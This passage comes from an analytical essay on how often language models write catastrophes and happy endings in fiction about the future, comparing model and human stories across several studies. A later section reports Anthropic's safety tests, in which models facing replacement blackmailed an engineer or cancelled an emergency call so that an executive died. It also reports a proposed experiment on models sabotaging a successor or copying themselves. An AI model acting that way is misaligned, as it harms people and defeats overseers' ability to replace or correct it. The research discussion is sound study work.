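It is doubtful how far these results apply to fiction. Most of the descriptions are lists of bullet points under headings such as health and the environment. A bullet point can describe humanity living in harmony with nature without recounting any events, whereas a story usually needs something to go wrong. Lantta remarks that the chatbots seldom explained how the world's values had come to change, the one exception being a future in which humanity meets extraterrestrials. The same models might well produce more catastrophes if asked for stories set in 2050, but this is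 an inference that Lantta did not test.

A chatbot could also describe a green and peaceful 2050 and still rate it as unlikely, so its descriptions don't necessarily show what it expects. *OptimismBench* (2026) tests forecasts alone, using pairs of opposite statements, such as that someone passes an exam and that the same person does not. The probabilities a model gives to the two should add up to 100 per cent, so the test can detect a consistent tilt towards the good outcome even though nobody knows the true odds. The 60 pairs cover everyday life, business, health and similar matters. Pairs about the world in 2050 would show whether chatbots expect the futures they describe.

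### Scenarios for planners

Organisations that plan for the long term also use chatbots to write futures. When these futures include a catastrophe, it is often because the user asked for one. Policy Horizons Canada's *Three ways ChatGPT could support strategic foresight* (2023) gives "make it more dystopian" as an example of what a planner might tell the chatbot. A well-known scheme by the futurist Jim Dator sorts futures into continued growth, collapse, discipline in the face of scarcity, and a transformation of values. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025), which describes a project that wrote novellas with the help of AI, uses Dator's types to get beyond a choice between utopia and dystopia. If a planner asks a model for one scenario of each type, a quarter of them will be collapses, whatever the model would have written without that instruction.

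Developers' tests of scenario-writing tools may not assess the plot at all. *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) used a small Llama model that drew on documents from the United Nations climate conferences. One human and several language models scored its answers for faithfulness to the documents, relevance and use of the context, and every average was above 70 per cent. A scenario could earn full marks on all three whether it ended in famine or in a treaty. The documents probably also influence the remedies in the scenarios, since papers from a climate conference are full of policy.

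Dator's scheme would still be useful to researchers because, unlike the one Sommer and von Querfurth used, it has a category for collapse. Sorting Lantta's 108 descriptions into Dator's four types would take a few days and would show, at least roughly, what share of the futures for each prompt are ruined.

### Small towns and festivals

The largest of these collections, from *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025), contains 11,800 stories and is not about the future. Rettberg and Wigers gave gpt-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential American story". They repeated it with other nationalities, such as Norwegian and Angolan, and collected 50 stories for each of 236 countries.

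In the typical American story, a woman returns to her home town after stressful years in the city. A childhood friend or an elderly neighbour tells her what is wrong, such as people moving away, a drought, or a developer who wants to knock down the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she decides to stay. In Norwegian stories, the heroine often walks into a forest, where spirits warn her about developers or approaching extreme weather, and then she too organises the community. In a story for Ghana, the young people have forgotten the village's traditions because of their smartphones, and the solution is a festival with traditional dances. In some Indian stories, the protagonist leaves for an education, but many of these protagonists come back.

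The prompts did not ask for stories set in the future, so this collection cannot show how often such stories include a catastrophe. It does show what one model wrote when the prompt named neither a threat nor a solution. The threats were mostly local, and Rettberg and Wigers found that the stories sanitised or avoided real-world conflicts. The solutions were social. For example, a festival brings neighbours together to face a drought, and the plot does not seem to require the festival to end it.

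The prompt probably has a lot to do with this. A nationality suggests heritage much as climate change suggests wind turbines, and a model asked for "a potential Norwegian story" may use fjords, forests and old customs because the prompt contains little else to go on. The evidence for the plot is also limited, because Rettberg and Wigers counted words across the collection but based their account of the plot on stories from selected countries. Their article was still awaiting peer review when it appeared in July 2025. Even so, the pattern they describe is strong, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models solve every problem with a gadget.

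### Do models favour technological remedies?

The best evidence that they do comes from the 14 climate stories, but it is less clear than it sounds. In TU Dortmund's press summary, *How ChatGPT Reports on Climate Change*, the humans in the stories take action and turn "especially" to renewable energy and other clean technologies. The article itself also lists protests, government policy, tree planting and changes in daily habits, and every story stresses cooperation.

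The test proposed earlier was to remove the technology from a story and ask whether the harm would go on. The governments in these stories need wind turbines to carry out their policy, and in most cases nobody would build the turbines without the policy, so the right entry is "both". In only one of the 14 stories is the remedy technological progress in general, and the people in that story also change their way of life. A coder could validly report a remedy share for these stories close to 100 per cent by including the "both" entries, or close to zero by leaving them out.

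The usual complaint about machine-written futures is that a breakthrough turns up because the plot needs it, like the filter that the laboratory in Leeds invents just in time. Solar panels are different, because renewable energy already exists and scientists and governments recommend it. Sommer and von Querfurth point out that the stories closely follow the way politicians, international organisations and the established press discuss the climate, so a model that writes about solar panels may only be repeating the ordinary view. To establish a preference for technology, a researcher would have to show that the stories rely on technology more than people do when they write about the climate.

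One reply is that people also propose radical alternatives, such as an economy that stops growing, and that none of these appears in the 14 stories. This would fit Rettberg and Wigers's description of language models as "normalising" because they amplify common patterns and drop unusual ones. But 14 stories are too few to show that the model wrote about radical alternatives less often than people do. If one human climate story in twenty included an end to growth, and the model matched this rate, the chance that all 14 stories would leave it out would be 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49 per cent. At a rate of one in five, the chance drops to about 4 per cent. The sample suggests only that the model rarely wrote about such alternatives.

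Technology appears almost everywhere in Lantta's descriptions, in medicine and work as well as energy, but most of them contain no catastrophe for it to end, so they do not count towards the share in which technology is the remedy. They come closest to describing a remedy when they deal with the climate. Lantta noticed that they very rarely mention environmental activism and took this as a sign of technological optimism, since activists have nothing to do in a world where technology has already solved climate change. In the ChatGPT stories of 2023, activism had helped to set the change in motion. This difference may have more to do with format than with the models, because a story, unlike a list, has to get from the problem to the solution.

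Lantta's material also includes politics. The most common theme, found in 87 of the 108 descriptions, is the ethical or human-centred use of technology, though Lantta often found it to be only a side note in an otherwise enthusiastic account of technology. The examples include artificial intelligence under "strict ethical frameworks". These rules are already in force by 2050, and the quoted passages do not mention a parliament that voted on them or a company that fought them. The climate stories treat their policies in much the same way. Both collections seem to lack political conflict rather than political remedies.

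The stories by nationality are the best counterexample. Some of them include a drought or an approaching storm, as the climate stories do, but the protagonist responds by bringing people together. The comparison is loose because different models wrote the two sets and the threats are much smaller in one of them. It still suggests that the kind of remedy depends on how the prompt frames the problem.

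If so, the remedy share should vary with the subject. A vaccine is the expected solution to a pandemic, in life as well as in fiction, whereas wars more often end in a treaty or a defeat. Suppose a model resolves 90 per cent of its pandemics with an invention, but only 10 per cent of its wars. Its remedy share would be 74 per cent in a study with 80 pandemic stories and 20 war stories, and 26 per cent if those numbers were reversed. A single remedy share for "stories about the future" therefore means little without the mix of threats. None of the three studies included prompts for a pandemic, a war or a hostile AI, and the evidence that models favour technology so far comes almost entirely from stories about the climate.

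## Comparisons with stories written by people

The planet heals in 13 of ChatGPT's 14 climate stories. That looks optimistic only when compared with how people would end a story on the same subject. Several researchers have compared models' stories with human ones, and most of their evidence suggests that the models' stories end more happily. It is harder to establish whether models also write fewer catastrophes, partly because the two largest comparisons took their prompts from the human stories.

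### Film plots

The clearest figures on endings are from 2024 and are already old. Tian and colleagues collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 recent English-language films, leaving out well-known ones so that GPT-4 was less likely to have memorised the plots. They gave the model each film's genres and a reworded title and opening situation, and had it write its own synopsis. Trained readers then assigned 440 of the human and GPT-4 synopses to seven story arcs. The human and GPT-4 shares differed most clearly for three of the arcs.

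| Story arc | Course of the main character's fortunes | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riches to Rags | Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus | Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Rags to Riches | Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The first two arcs, which both end badly, make up 23.9 per cent of the human synopses and 3.0 per cent of GPT-4's, a ratio of about eight to one. Chance alone would not produce a gap this wide, but the ratio is imprecise. If roughly half of the 440 synopses were GPT-4's, its 3.0 per cent is only six or seven synopses, so the true ratio could well be five or twelve to one.

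GPT-4's stories also reached the major setback and the climax earlier than the human writers' stories did, and their main characters felt better on average, especially in the second half. One reader of a later batch of GPT-4 stories complained that the characters never faced real risk and often settled their conflicts by "talking it out" or through some "community effort". These resolutions sound much like the festivals in Rettberg and Wigers's stories by nationality, and very different from a last-minute invention.

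The shortage of sad endings seems to reflect the model's default more than an inability, since it could write one when asked, though not reliably. When given a particular arc to follow, it succeeded 54 per cent of the time on average. The figures only partly support Tian and colleagues' conclusion that it struggled with plots that go downhill. It managed a gradual fall in only 33 per cent of attempts, but a rise followed by a sharp fall in 67 per cent. Its success rate was also 33 per cent for the "Cinderella" arc, which ends happily after a rise and a fall.

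Man in a Hole, a fall followed by a recovery, was the most common arc in both the human and the GPT-4 synopses, and accounted for more than half of GPT-4's. The fall can be a pandemic or the loss of a bakery, so the catastrophe rate could be close to zero or above 50 per cent.

The arcs are slightly more informative about the unresolved rate. A story that ends in unstopped mass death usually ends badly for its main character too, so a model that rarely writes falling arcs probably has a low unresolved rate. This inference is weak because a character can prosper in a ruined world. The sample also covered films of all kinds, and Tian and colleagues did not report the arcs of stories about the future separately.

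### Science fiction

Nonaka and Perry came closer to the subject in 2025 by studying only science fiction. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash write about 250 stories each, using a template to plan the characters and plot before writing the story. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. A model picked out the science fiction, and the researchers kept stories of roughly 3,000 to 15,000 words.

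They scored each positive tie between characters as +1 and each negative tie as −1, then averaged the scores within each story. The average converts easily into the share of ties that are positive:

share of positive ties = (1 + average score) / 2

| Writer | Stories | Average score | Share of positive ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 251 | 0.659 | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 249 | 0.374 | 69% |
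| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 | 0.312 | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 249 | 0.235 | 62% |
| People | 168 | −0.061 | 47% |

All four models wrote friendlier casts than the human authors, but the models also differed a good deal from one another. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini was larger than that between GPT-4o mini and people. The human stories varied most. A human story one standard deviation above the human average had about 67 per cent positive ties, more than the average story by GPT-4o mini or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

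The study's findings on how ties between characters were grouped may be its closest evidence about catastrophe. Characters who met in cheerful passages tended to form tight groups in the models' stories, while in the human stories the tighter groups were made up of characters who met in grim passages. A disaster that strikes a whole crew at once would produce a group like that, so the human stories may have contained more shared disasters. This is only an inference, since other grim group scenes, such as a bitter family dinner, would have the same effect.

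The human stories are a poor match for the models'. Most are probably many decades old, and their writers had no template to plan from. The rule excluding small or sparse character networks also removed 87 of the 255 human stories. These probably included some of the grimmest, because a lone survivor has no other characters to form ties with.

### Longer stories by newer models

The largest and newest comparison comes from StoryScope, the automatic questionnaire that Russell and colleagues published in 2026. It covers Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, each of which wrote a story for almost all of the 10,272 prompts. The human stories are published short stories averaging about 6,400 words. Several of the largest differences are in plots and endings.

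| Feature | Human stories | Models' stories (average of five models) |
|---|---|---|
| The main character's choices bring about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Inner understanding or acceptance resolves the main events | 27% | 47% |
| The story has no subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The narrator comments on the story's themes | 52% | 77% |
| The main character's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |

The models' plots also had fewer time jumps and a more continuous chain of cause and effect. Russell and colleagues describe human writers as more comfortable with ambiguous endings. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) found a similar difference when it compared characters in human stories with those in stories by models of eight sizes. Most of the human stories left some aspect of a character open at the end, while the models were more likely to give characters a definite conclusion.

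A story can resolve its plot and still end in catastrophe. If the fever kills everyone in the county except Dorothy, and she comes to terms with it alone in her reading room, StoryScope could record a resolution through inner acceptance, while the coding scheme for catastrophes would record mass harm that nothing stopped. None of StoryScope's core features measures whether an ending is happy or sad, so the direct evidence for happier endings still comes mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024.

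The figure for inner resolutions is also a reason to doubt that models usually rely on inventions to end catastrophes. If nearly half of a model's catastrophes ended through an inner change such as acceptance, inventions could resolve at most slightly more than half, and fewer if some ended through politics or luck. But this assumes that stories with catastrophes resolve like the rest, which Russell and colleagues did not test.

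Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since the human authors worked without such instructions. The model that wrote the prompts was told to convey the human story's theme and offer a "conflict or question to explore". In one sample prompt, a bone expert helps the police with burned remains, and the writer is to show how the case changes her, "forever altering her perspective on the living and the dead". A model that ends this story with a lesson learned is following the prompt. The prompts were also at most 120 words long, which leaves little room for anything beyond the main plot and could account for some of the missing subplots.

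The five models also differed from one another. Gemini had the tidiest endings and the bleakest settings, with 88 per cent of its stories labelled bleak and oppressive. Whether the plot was a siege or an ordeal also helped distinguish Gemini's stories from those of the other models. Events in Claude's stories escalated less than in any other writer's, and its stories tended to have quiet endings and epilogues. GPT-5.4 more often left reconciliations incomplete or ambiguous.

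Gemini's combination is what you would expect from a model that writes catastrophes and then resolves them, but a bleak setting need not involve mass harm. A researcher could check whether Gemini's settings do fairly easily, because the stories are public and the study would only need to add the catastrophe questions to the existing ones.

Training may help explain the tidy endings. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, were much less accurate at picking the better of two stories when it was the human one. But Liu and colleagues cite research in which people found human endings more surprising and preferred them.

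### The same prompt for people and models

People and models rarely get exactly the same prompt, but in *Experimental Narratives*, Beguš (2023) gave both one of two openings, followed by "Please continue the story". In one opening, a human creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. In the other, someone else falls in love with the artificial human. In June 2019, 250 American crowdworkers each wrote one continuation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 40 each in March 2023, and Meta's Llama 3 wrote another 50 in May 2024.

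The study deliberately used crowdworkers rather than professional writers. Beguš told Jason Pohl, who wrote about the study for the University of California, that she was interested in "averageness" because most people are not professional writers. The crowdworkers' stories are arguably a better baseline than published fiction for what people in general write.

The models mostly avoided rogue AI plots, even though a prompt about an artificial human lends itself to one. Beguš describes the GPT stories as "overwhelmingly techno-positive", with few failed romances and a closing moral such as "love knows no boundaries". Llama's stories were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's. Violence towards humans or humanoids was a theme only in the stories written by people, one of which included a war with robots as a new species.

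Beguš tested whether the GPT models could supply a missing character's name in passages from various works, and concluded that they had memorised *The Terminator*, *Frankenstein* and *Ex Machina*, among many others. The crowdworkers named all three as influences. The models and the crowdworkers had therefore been exposed to much of the same material, so unfamiliarity with darker plots doesn't explain why their stories differ.

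One GPT-4 story does contain a threat on a mass scale. A secret organisation planning an army of humanoids without free will blackmails Dr Elara Morgan, who has fallen in love with her creation, Aria. Morgan and Aria collect evidence and expose the organisation, "saving countless lives". Nobody builds the army, so the threat never becomes a catastrophe. Aria stays loyal, so there is no rogue AI plot either. Publicity ends the threat, but a coder might hesitate over how to classify this because Aria is herself an invention.

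The study is much better evidence about tone than about catastrophe. Both openings are about love, which probably kept many writers from writing about mass death, and Beguš did not count catastrophes. If the war with robots was the only catastrophe in the 250 human stories, the rate was 0.4 per cent. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote catastrophes at the same rate, there would be a 73 per cent chance of finding none in their 80 stories. Comparing the rates properly would need an opening that leads people to write catastrophes more often.

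### Danish students on life in 2060

Climate change does lead people to write stories about catastrophe. In a project at the University of Southern Denmark (SDU), students from five Danish high schools wrote short stories about life in 2060 for their English classes. According to SDU's *New Study*, two-thirds of the 152 participants described a dystopian future. The researchers had encouraged them to consider a positive narrative, but almost none wrote one. A sizeable group of stories were therefore neither dystopian nor positive, and a coder with only those two labels would have to misclassify them.

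*Young people imagine a dystopian future due to climate change*, the researchers' own article in ScienceNordic, reports that disasters such as killer heat waves and unbreathable air were at the centre of nearly all the stories. Counting these disasters would put the catastrophe rate close to 100 per cent, well above the dystopian share, but the assignment had already supplied the climate crisis. The students had also attended workshops and research presentations on the subject before writing.

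Technology appears in these stories too, mostly as shelter. People live in domes under the sea, on boats, or on spaceships that have left the planet. In one story, five-year-old Alfred knows everyone in his city because he has never been outside its dome. In several others, the technology that keeps people alive also cuts them off from nature and makes them unhappy. A dome might count as a technological remedy because it protects the people inside, but it does nothing to stop the flood. In ChatGPT's climate stories, clean energy helps to end the warming. A study that compared how often each kind of remedy appears could miss this difference if it didn't separate technology that shelters people from technology that ends the catastrophe.

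The gap between the students' two-thirds and ChatGPT's one unhappy ending in 14 stories is large enough to be interesting, but the tasks were quite different. The students had to imagine life in 2060, while ChatGPT's prompt gave no date, and its happy endings depended on the prompt's neutral wording. The students' stories also cluster by school. With a correlation of even 0.1 within each school, the 152 stories would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 39 independent stories.

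Many of the students told their teachers that they wrote dystopias because they wanted to write good stories and hopeful ones did not interest them. Their stories therefore reflect what they think makes good fiction, and only partly what they expect to happen. Bryan Yazell, one of the researchers, also points to the influence of films, television and the news. Language models have learned from much of the same culture, so it is a little surprising that their default climate stories are so much happier.

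Surveys measure views of the future more directly than stories do. ScienceNordic cites one in which two-thirds of people aged 16 to 25 said that thinking about the future made them feel sad, scared and anxious. That figure isn't directly comparable with the students' two-thirds, which counts plots rather than feelings. Neither figure separates hopes for one's own life from expectations for the world. Someone can look forward to a career and a family while expecting the world to get worse, and a story about one person's life in 2060 mixes the two.

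A survey is also a poor baseline for fiction, because a story doesn't have to match its writer's outlook. A cheerful person may write about a disaster because it makes a better plot. Lantta's comparison of chatbots with pessimistic young adults is more reasonable, since the chatbots wrote descriptions meant to show what the future could be like.

### What the prompts hide

Each comparison gave the models different information about the human stories.

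| Comparison | What people wrote | What the models received |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Film plots, in Wikipedia's summaries | The film's genres and a reworded title and opening situation |
| Nonaka and Perry | Published science fiction, mostly old | A template for characters, plot and story |
| Russell and colleagues | Published short stories | A prompt inferred from the finished story |
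| Beguš | Crowdworkers' continuations | The same opening as the crowdworkers |

A prompt based on a human story tends to include the story's catastrophe, such as a plague, if there is one. If the prompt describes a peaceful town instead, a model that would often have chosen a plague is more likely to leave it out. Both effects pull the model's catastrophe rate towards the human one, so similar rates in the film or StoryScope comparison would be weak evidence that models and people choose catastrophe equally often. The prompt usually leaves the ending open, so differences between the writers can show there. This may partly explain why both comparisons found such clear differences in how stories end.

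The comparison also depends on which human stories are used. At least about a quarter of the film synopses ended badly for the main character, while two-thirds of the Danish students' stories were dystopian. A model that ended half of its stories badly would probably seem more pessimistic than the films but less so than the students. Published fiction has passed through editors, who presumably prefer some tension, and the students were writing for a teacher.

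The choice of model also affects the comparison. In Li and colleagues' study, the base model wrote more conflict than the human authors, and the fully trained version wrote less. The same model could therefore write darker stories than people at one stage of its training and happier ones at another.

Beguš's experiment shows that it is practical to give the same openings to models and a few hundred crowdworkers, so a study of catastrophe could do this too. Recruiting people would be harder now than in June 2019, when they had no chatbot to ask for help, because researchers would have to make sure that the crowdworkers wrote the stories themselves.

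## Experiments that change the prompt

Beguš's writers would presumably have put more mass death in their stories if she had given them an opening about a quarantine instead of her two about love. A researcher can measure how much a prompt matters by changing one feature of it and comparing the catastrophe rates.

Six features of a prompt seem likely to affect how often the stories contain catastrophes: a genre label such as "science fiction", dramatic wording, a threat planted in the opening, a request for realism, artificial intelligence as the subject, and repeated requests to continue. Nobody seems to have changed any of these and counted catastrophes, though some researchers have changed one and measured something else. Others have put the harm into the prompt themselves, and their work shows how easily people can attribute to a model what was already in its prompt.

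### Harm that the user asked for

In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write short fictional scenarios set in the United States in 2029. They started from a list of 50 harms that generative AI might do through the media and asked for three scenarios about each, naming the harm in the prompt. Anyone who read the scenarios without the prompts would mistake them for the model's forecast of a miserable year, full of polarisation and sensational news, all caused by generative AI. GPT-4 then rewrote every scenario as if Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which imposes transparency duties on certain AI systems, were in force. The researchers checked the scenarios against the harms and dropped 11 of the 50 harms. A group of 234 people then rated the remaining scenarios for severity, plausibility and two other qualities.

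That is a sensible way to think about a law, but it provides no evidence about what GPT-4 writes by default, and sensational news is not mass harm. The prompt also supplied the remedy, so finding that laws put things right in these stories would show only that GPT-4 can follow an instruction about a law. Even then, according to the raters, the transparency rules helped with harms to jobs and well-being but did little for social cohesion or security.

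In a preliminary trial for the same study, Barnett and colleagues prompted GPT-4 ten times with each of ten broad themes and let it choose the specific impact. Under "well-being", nine of the ten scenarios included mental harm, two included addiction, two included damage to reputation, and none included physical harm. The researchers found this range too narrow for their purposes and switched to naming each harm in the prompt.

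If stories about the future follow the same pattern, a prompt that asks for "a disaster in 2080" without saying which may produce the same one or two disasters nearly every time. The remedy share would then depend largely on which disaster the model produces most often. This is an inference from a trial about the media, but the trial would be easy to repeat with "disaster" as the theme.

The same confusion occurs with stories about real AI systems. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences how GPT-4 had tricked a human worker into helping it past a test meant to keep out bots, and the audience of *The Daily Show* gasped. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that researchers had told the model to hire a human for that purpose, told it to call itself Mary Brown, and given it a credit card.

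### Chekhov's gun

Anton Chekhov advised writers that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later. Most stories in a model's training text probably follow some version of this rule, so when a prompt includes a threatening detail, the model may write the disaster it suggests. If a user mentions a sea wall, for example, a flood becomes the obvious thing to write, even though the user didn't ask for one.

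Anthropic's researchers raised this problem about their own safety tests, in which a model had the chance to act against the company it worked for. In the best-known test, a model reads a company's emails and learns that it will soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge of replacing it is having an affair. Few real office inboxes contain both facts and so little else that matters. In his blog post *Agentic Misalignment*, Simon Willison quotes the researchers' caveat that the prompts put many important facts right next to each other. They thought this might have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model tends to use all the information it is given.

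Another test used an even more obvious plot device. An executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room at 67°C with too little oxygen. An automatic call to the emergency services will go out in 30 seconds. The alert includes a code that cancels the call and a note that using it may affect the occupant's safety. Seven of the ten models in Anthropic's chart cancelled the call more than half the time.

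The chart also provides some evidence against the simplest version of the Chekhov's gun explanation. It includes only models that cancelled the call at most 1 per cent of the time in a control version, where they had no reason to want the executive dead. Those models needed a motive as well as the code. But the researchers had planted the motive too, and a competent thriller writer would also use the code when the story supplied a motive and leave it unused when it didn't. The chart also can't show how common it is for models to use the code without a motive, because Anthropic left out the ones that did.

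A similar control would work for stories about the future. Half the openings would mention a sea wall, and the other half would use about as many words to mention something harmless, such as a bench. The second half needs the harmless detail because adding any sentence changes the story somewhat. The coders should also record the kind of catastrophe, as these invented figures show.

| Opening mentions | Stories with a flood | Stories with another catastrophe | Catastrophe rate |
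|---|---|---|---|
| A bench | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| A sea wall | 25% | 10% | 35% |

The wall raises the flood rate by 23 points but the catastrophe rate by only 15, because some of the flooded stories would otherwise have had a fever or a war. The increase in floods therefore overstates how much bleaker the wall made the futures, but it includes part of the model's response that the catastrophe rate misses.

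Some safety research now includes small variations of this kind. When Anthropic publishes case studies of troubling behaviour in simulated workplaces, it includes any near-copies it has in which the scenario is described slightly differently. If the behaviour disappears when one sentence changes, the wording of that sentence was a large part of the cause.

### What a model does with a premise

A model may also change a threat that the prompt states outright. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, gave four models 20 statements and asked for a 500-word story in which each statement was true. Ten of the statements were conspiracy theories and ten were fictions. All the stories about the fictions followed the same pattern, in which, for example, nobody believes in unicorns until someone goes deep into the jungle and finds one. None of the stories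 took place in a world where unicorns are ordinary animals.

The conspiracy theories produced similar plots. In most of GPT-4 Turbo's stories, a secret group maintains a lie until somebody exposes it. Some of the other models' stories didn't make the statement true. ChatGPT's stories often mentioned it but did little with it. In some of the stories by Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, a small open model, it remained one person's private belief.

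These models date from 2023, and newer ones may handle premises better. If the pattern persists, it would distort a study of catastrophe. Suppose the premise is "the sea has drowned every coastal city". A story that followed the unicorn pattern would open in a dry city, introduce a scientist nobody believes, and prove her right in the last paragraph. It would end in the middle of the flood, so the coder would mark it as unresolved. If the same story had begun with the flood, it would have had 500 words to resolve it. The unresolved rate could therefore rise because the model puts the premise at the end, even if its tendency to write unhappy endings hasn't changed.

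Khatun and Brown attribute the pattern to the models' lack of a stable picture of the world to alter. They had asked nine models about 885 statements, varying the wording of the question, and only two models gave reasonably consistent answers. One model confirmed that Canadian butter had changed in consistency in 2021, but denied it when the user claimed to believe it. This inconsistency is a good reason to test several wordings of any prompt. It explains the stories less convincingly, because the instruction itself marked the statement as surprising. A person told to write a story "where the following statement is true: unicorns exist" might well write about their discovery too.

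### Genre labels, wording and realism

Nobody appears to have tested whether the words "science fiction" in a prompt raise the catastrophe rate, though it is reasonable to expect that they would. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab asks why people always imagine science fiction as a dystopia. If the training text has the same association, a model would probably reproduce it. Nonaka and Perry's collection can't be used to test this because it had no matching stories without the label.

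The effect of dramatic wording is hard to separate from the effect of content. The closest evidence is that Sommer and von Querfurth's test stories about a "climate catastrophe" lacked happy endings, but "catastrophe" is a dramatic word that also names the harm. A clean test would keep the facts the same and change only the style.

Catherine Clarke, a cultural historian, and Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, varied the style and detail of their prompts. They gave a chatbot the beginning of a story and asked it to finish. According to Scientific American, crude prompts led to flat stories, and more refined prompts led to more literary prose. This early result concerns the quality of the writing and does not include a count of what happened in the plots.

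A refined prompt usually contains more of the user's own ideas, so less of the story comes from the model. A minimal prompt such as "Write a story set in 2080" is therefore useful for measuring a model's defaults, even though it is unlikely to produce good fiction.

Asking for realism could raise or lower the rate of catastrophe. In most towns in most years, nothing kills a tenth of the population, so a realistic story about Dorothy's library would probably be about something ordinary, such as its chairs. But most of the undesirable futures in Lantta's collection came in response to the word "probable". Those were descriptions rather than stories, so the effect on fiction remains untested.

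### Keavney's two-by-two

*Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, a post by Mark Keavney on the forum LessWrong, proposes an experiment that combines wording, genre and realism, with AI as the subject. Keavney hypothesizes that models misbehave in safety tests partly because they have absorbed the rogue AI plot from fiction and apply it outside fiction.

The model under test reads a scenario in which another language model learns that a newer model with different values will replace it. The researcher writes the scenario in either dramatic or plain language, then asks the model under test either to write a science fiction story based on it or to predict realistically what will happen. In each of the four resulting conditions, the researcher counts how often the AI in the answer misbehaves, for instance by sabotaging its replacement or copying itself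 to another computer.

Keavney later ran a preliminary version with ChatGPT and Claude, using one scenario about a hypothetical model. This was enough to try out the design but not to establish a general rate.

Different results would mean quite different things. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Possible result | Story, dramatic | Story, plain | Prediction, dramatic | Prediction, plain |
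|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the instruction matters | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Wording matters, but only in fiction | 80% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Wording matters in predictions too | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Neither matters | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions are darker than stories | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

If only the instruction matters, the model can use the rogue AI plot in a present-day setting when asked for science fiction. Keavney expected at least this result, which would be unsurprising because the plot is familiar from films about robots. If dramatic wording makes a difference within fiction, style alone can bring out the plot. His hypothesis would gain the most support if dramatic wording also made the predictions darker, since the model would then be applying a convention of fiction to an answer that is supposed to be realistic.

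If neither feature matters, the scenario itself probably leads the models to write catastrophes. A story about an AI that is about to be replaced by a rival sets up a disaster, whatever style it is written in.

A model's predictions might plausibly be darker than its stories for two reasons. The chat models in Beguš's study wrote mostly kind artificial humans, so a model may write gentle fiction by default. Recent models have also probably been trained on news coverage of AI systems that blackmailed people in tests. If such a model predicted misbehaviour, the prediction would be well informed and wouldn't be evidence that the model was repeating science fiction.

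The strongest result would also have a more ordinary explanation, because dramatic wording can imply additional facts. "The engineers would switch to the new model on Friday" and "On Friday the engineers would kill it" describe the same event, but the second suggests that someone there thinks of the model as alive. A careful forecaster would take that into account. Before running the experiment, a researcher could ask people whether the two versions of each prompt imply the same facts, and rewrite any pairs that don't.

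A reader of the proposal found the difference between the two instructions unclear, perhaps because the scenario is still invented when the user asks for a prediction, and the model may simply predict what usually happens in such stories. Anthropic's blackmail tests provide some evidence that a model behaves differently when it appears to believe a scenario is real. Willison quotes the finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real. One would expect the opposite if the model had only been acting out a story. But the researchers did not assign that belief at random, so whatever led the model to call the situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

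The number of answers matters more here than in a simple comparison. With 100 independent answers in each condition, the 30-point effect of wording on fiction in the table's second row would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Showing that wording affects fiction more than predictions requires subtracting one effect from the other, which increases the margin to about 17 points. A real but modest difference between the two effects would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

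None of these results would be a catastrophe rate, because an AI can copy itself to another computer without killing anybody. Researchers could measure that rate with little change to the design, by replacing the scenario with neutral openings about the future and having the coders count mass harm.

Another useful experiment would replace the AI with a person, such as a warehouse night manager who learns that a younger man with other ideas will have his job by Friday. If the manager sabotages the handover as often as the AI does, the model is writing a familiar story about threatened employees, and the rogue AI plot explains little of the sabotage. This is the most direct way to test the effect of having AI as the subject, which is the one remaining feature besides repeated requests. General impressions don't help much. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the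 dangers of AI, told Scientific American that every article about the group's early AI work had a Terminator in it, but that was a habit of journalists, which may not carry over to a model's stories.

### Instructions the reader never sees

Many chatbots have a system prompt, standing instructions that come before the conversation and that the user may never read. It can affect a story as much as anything the user types. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern describes a man who complained that Anthropic's Claude 4 models could not do even the simplest copyediting. The cause was an old system prompt written for ChatGPT. A user whose chatbot keeps writing stories about the end of the world may want to check their own settings first.

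In November 2025, Gwern had Gemini 3 Pro write system prompts for fiction and tested them on GPT-5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 using science fiction short stories, with mixed results. This was an informal trial of writing quality, so it doesn't show whether such prompts make mass harm more or less common. It does suggest that researchers should report the full system prompt, and that a model may produce different results in a company's app than it does without the app's instructions.

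A persona is a narrower instruction, such as "you are a cynical writer". Jung and colleagues tested hopeful and cynical personas only on story planning. A study of catastrophe would need finished stories, because a model with a cynical persona could plan a story about a plague and still end it with a cure.

Models may also adopt a persona only partly. In role-playing tests, models have played villains less faithfully than heroes, apparently because of their safety training. If the same happens in fiction, a model asked for a ruthless AI might produce one that is only rude, and the researcher would measure a weaker effect than expected from the persona.

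### "Continue"

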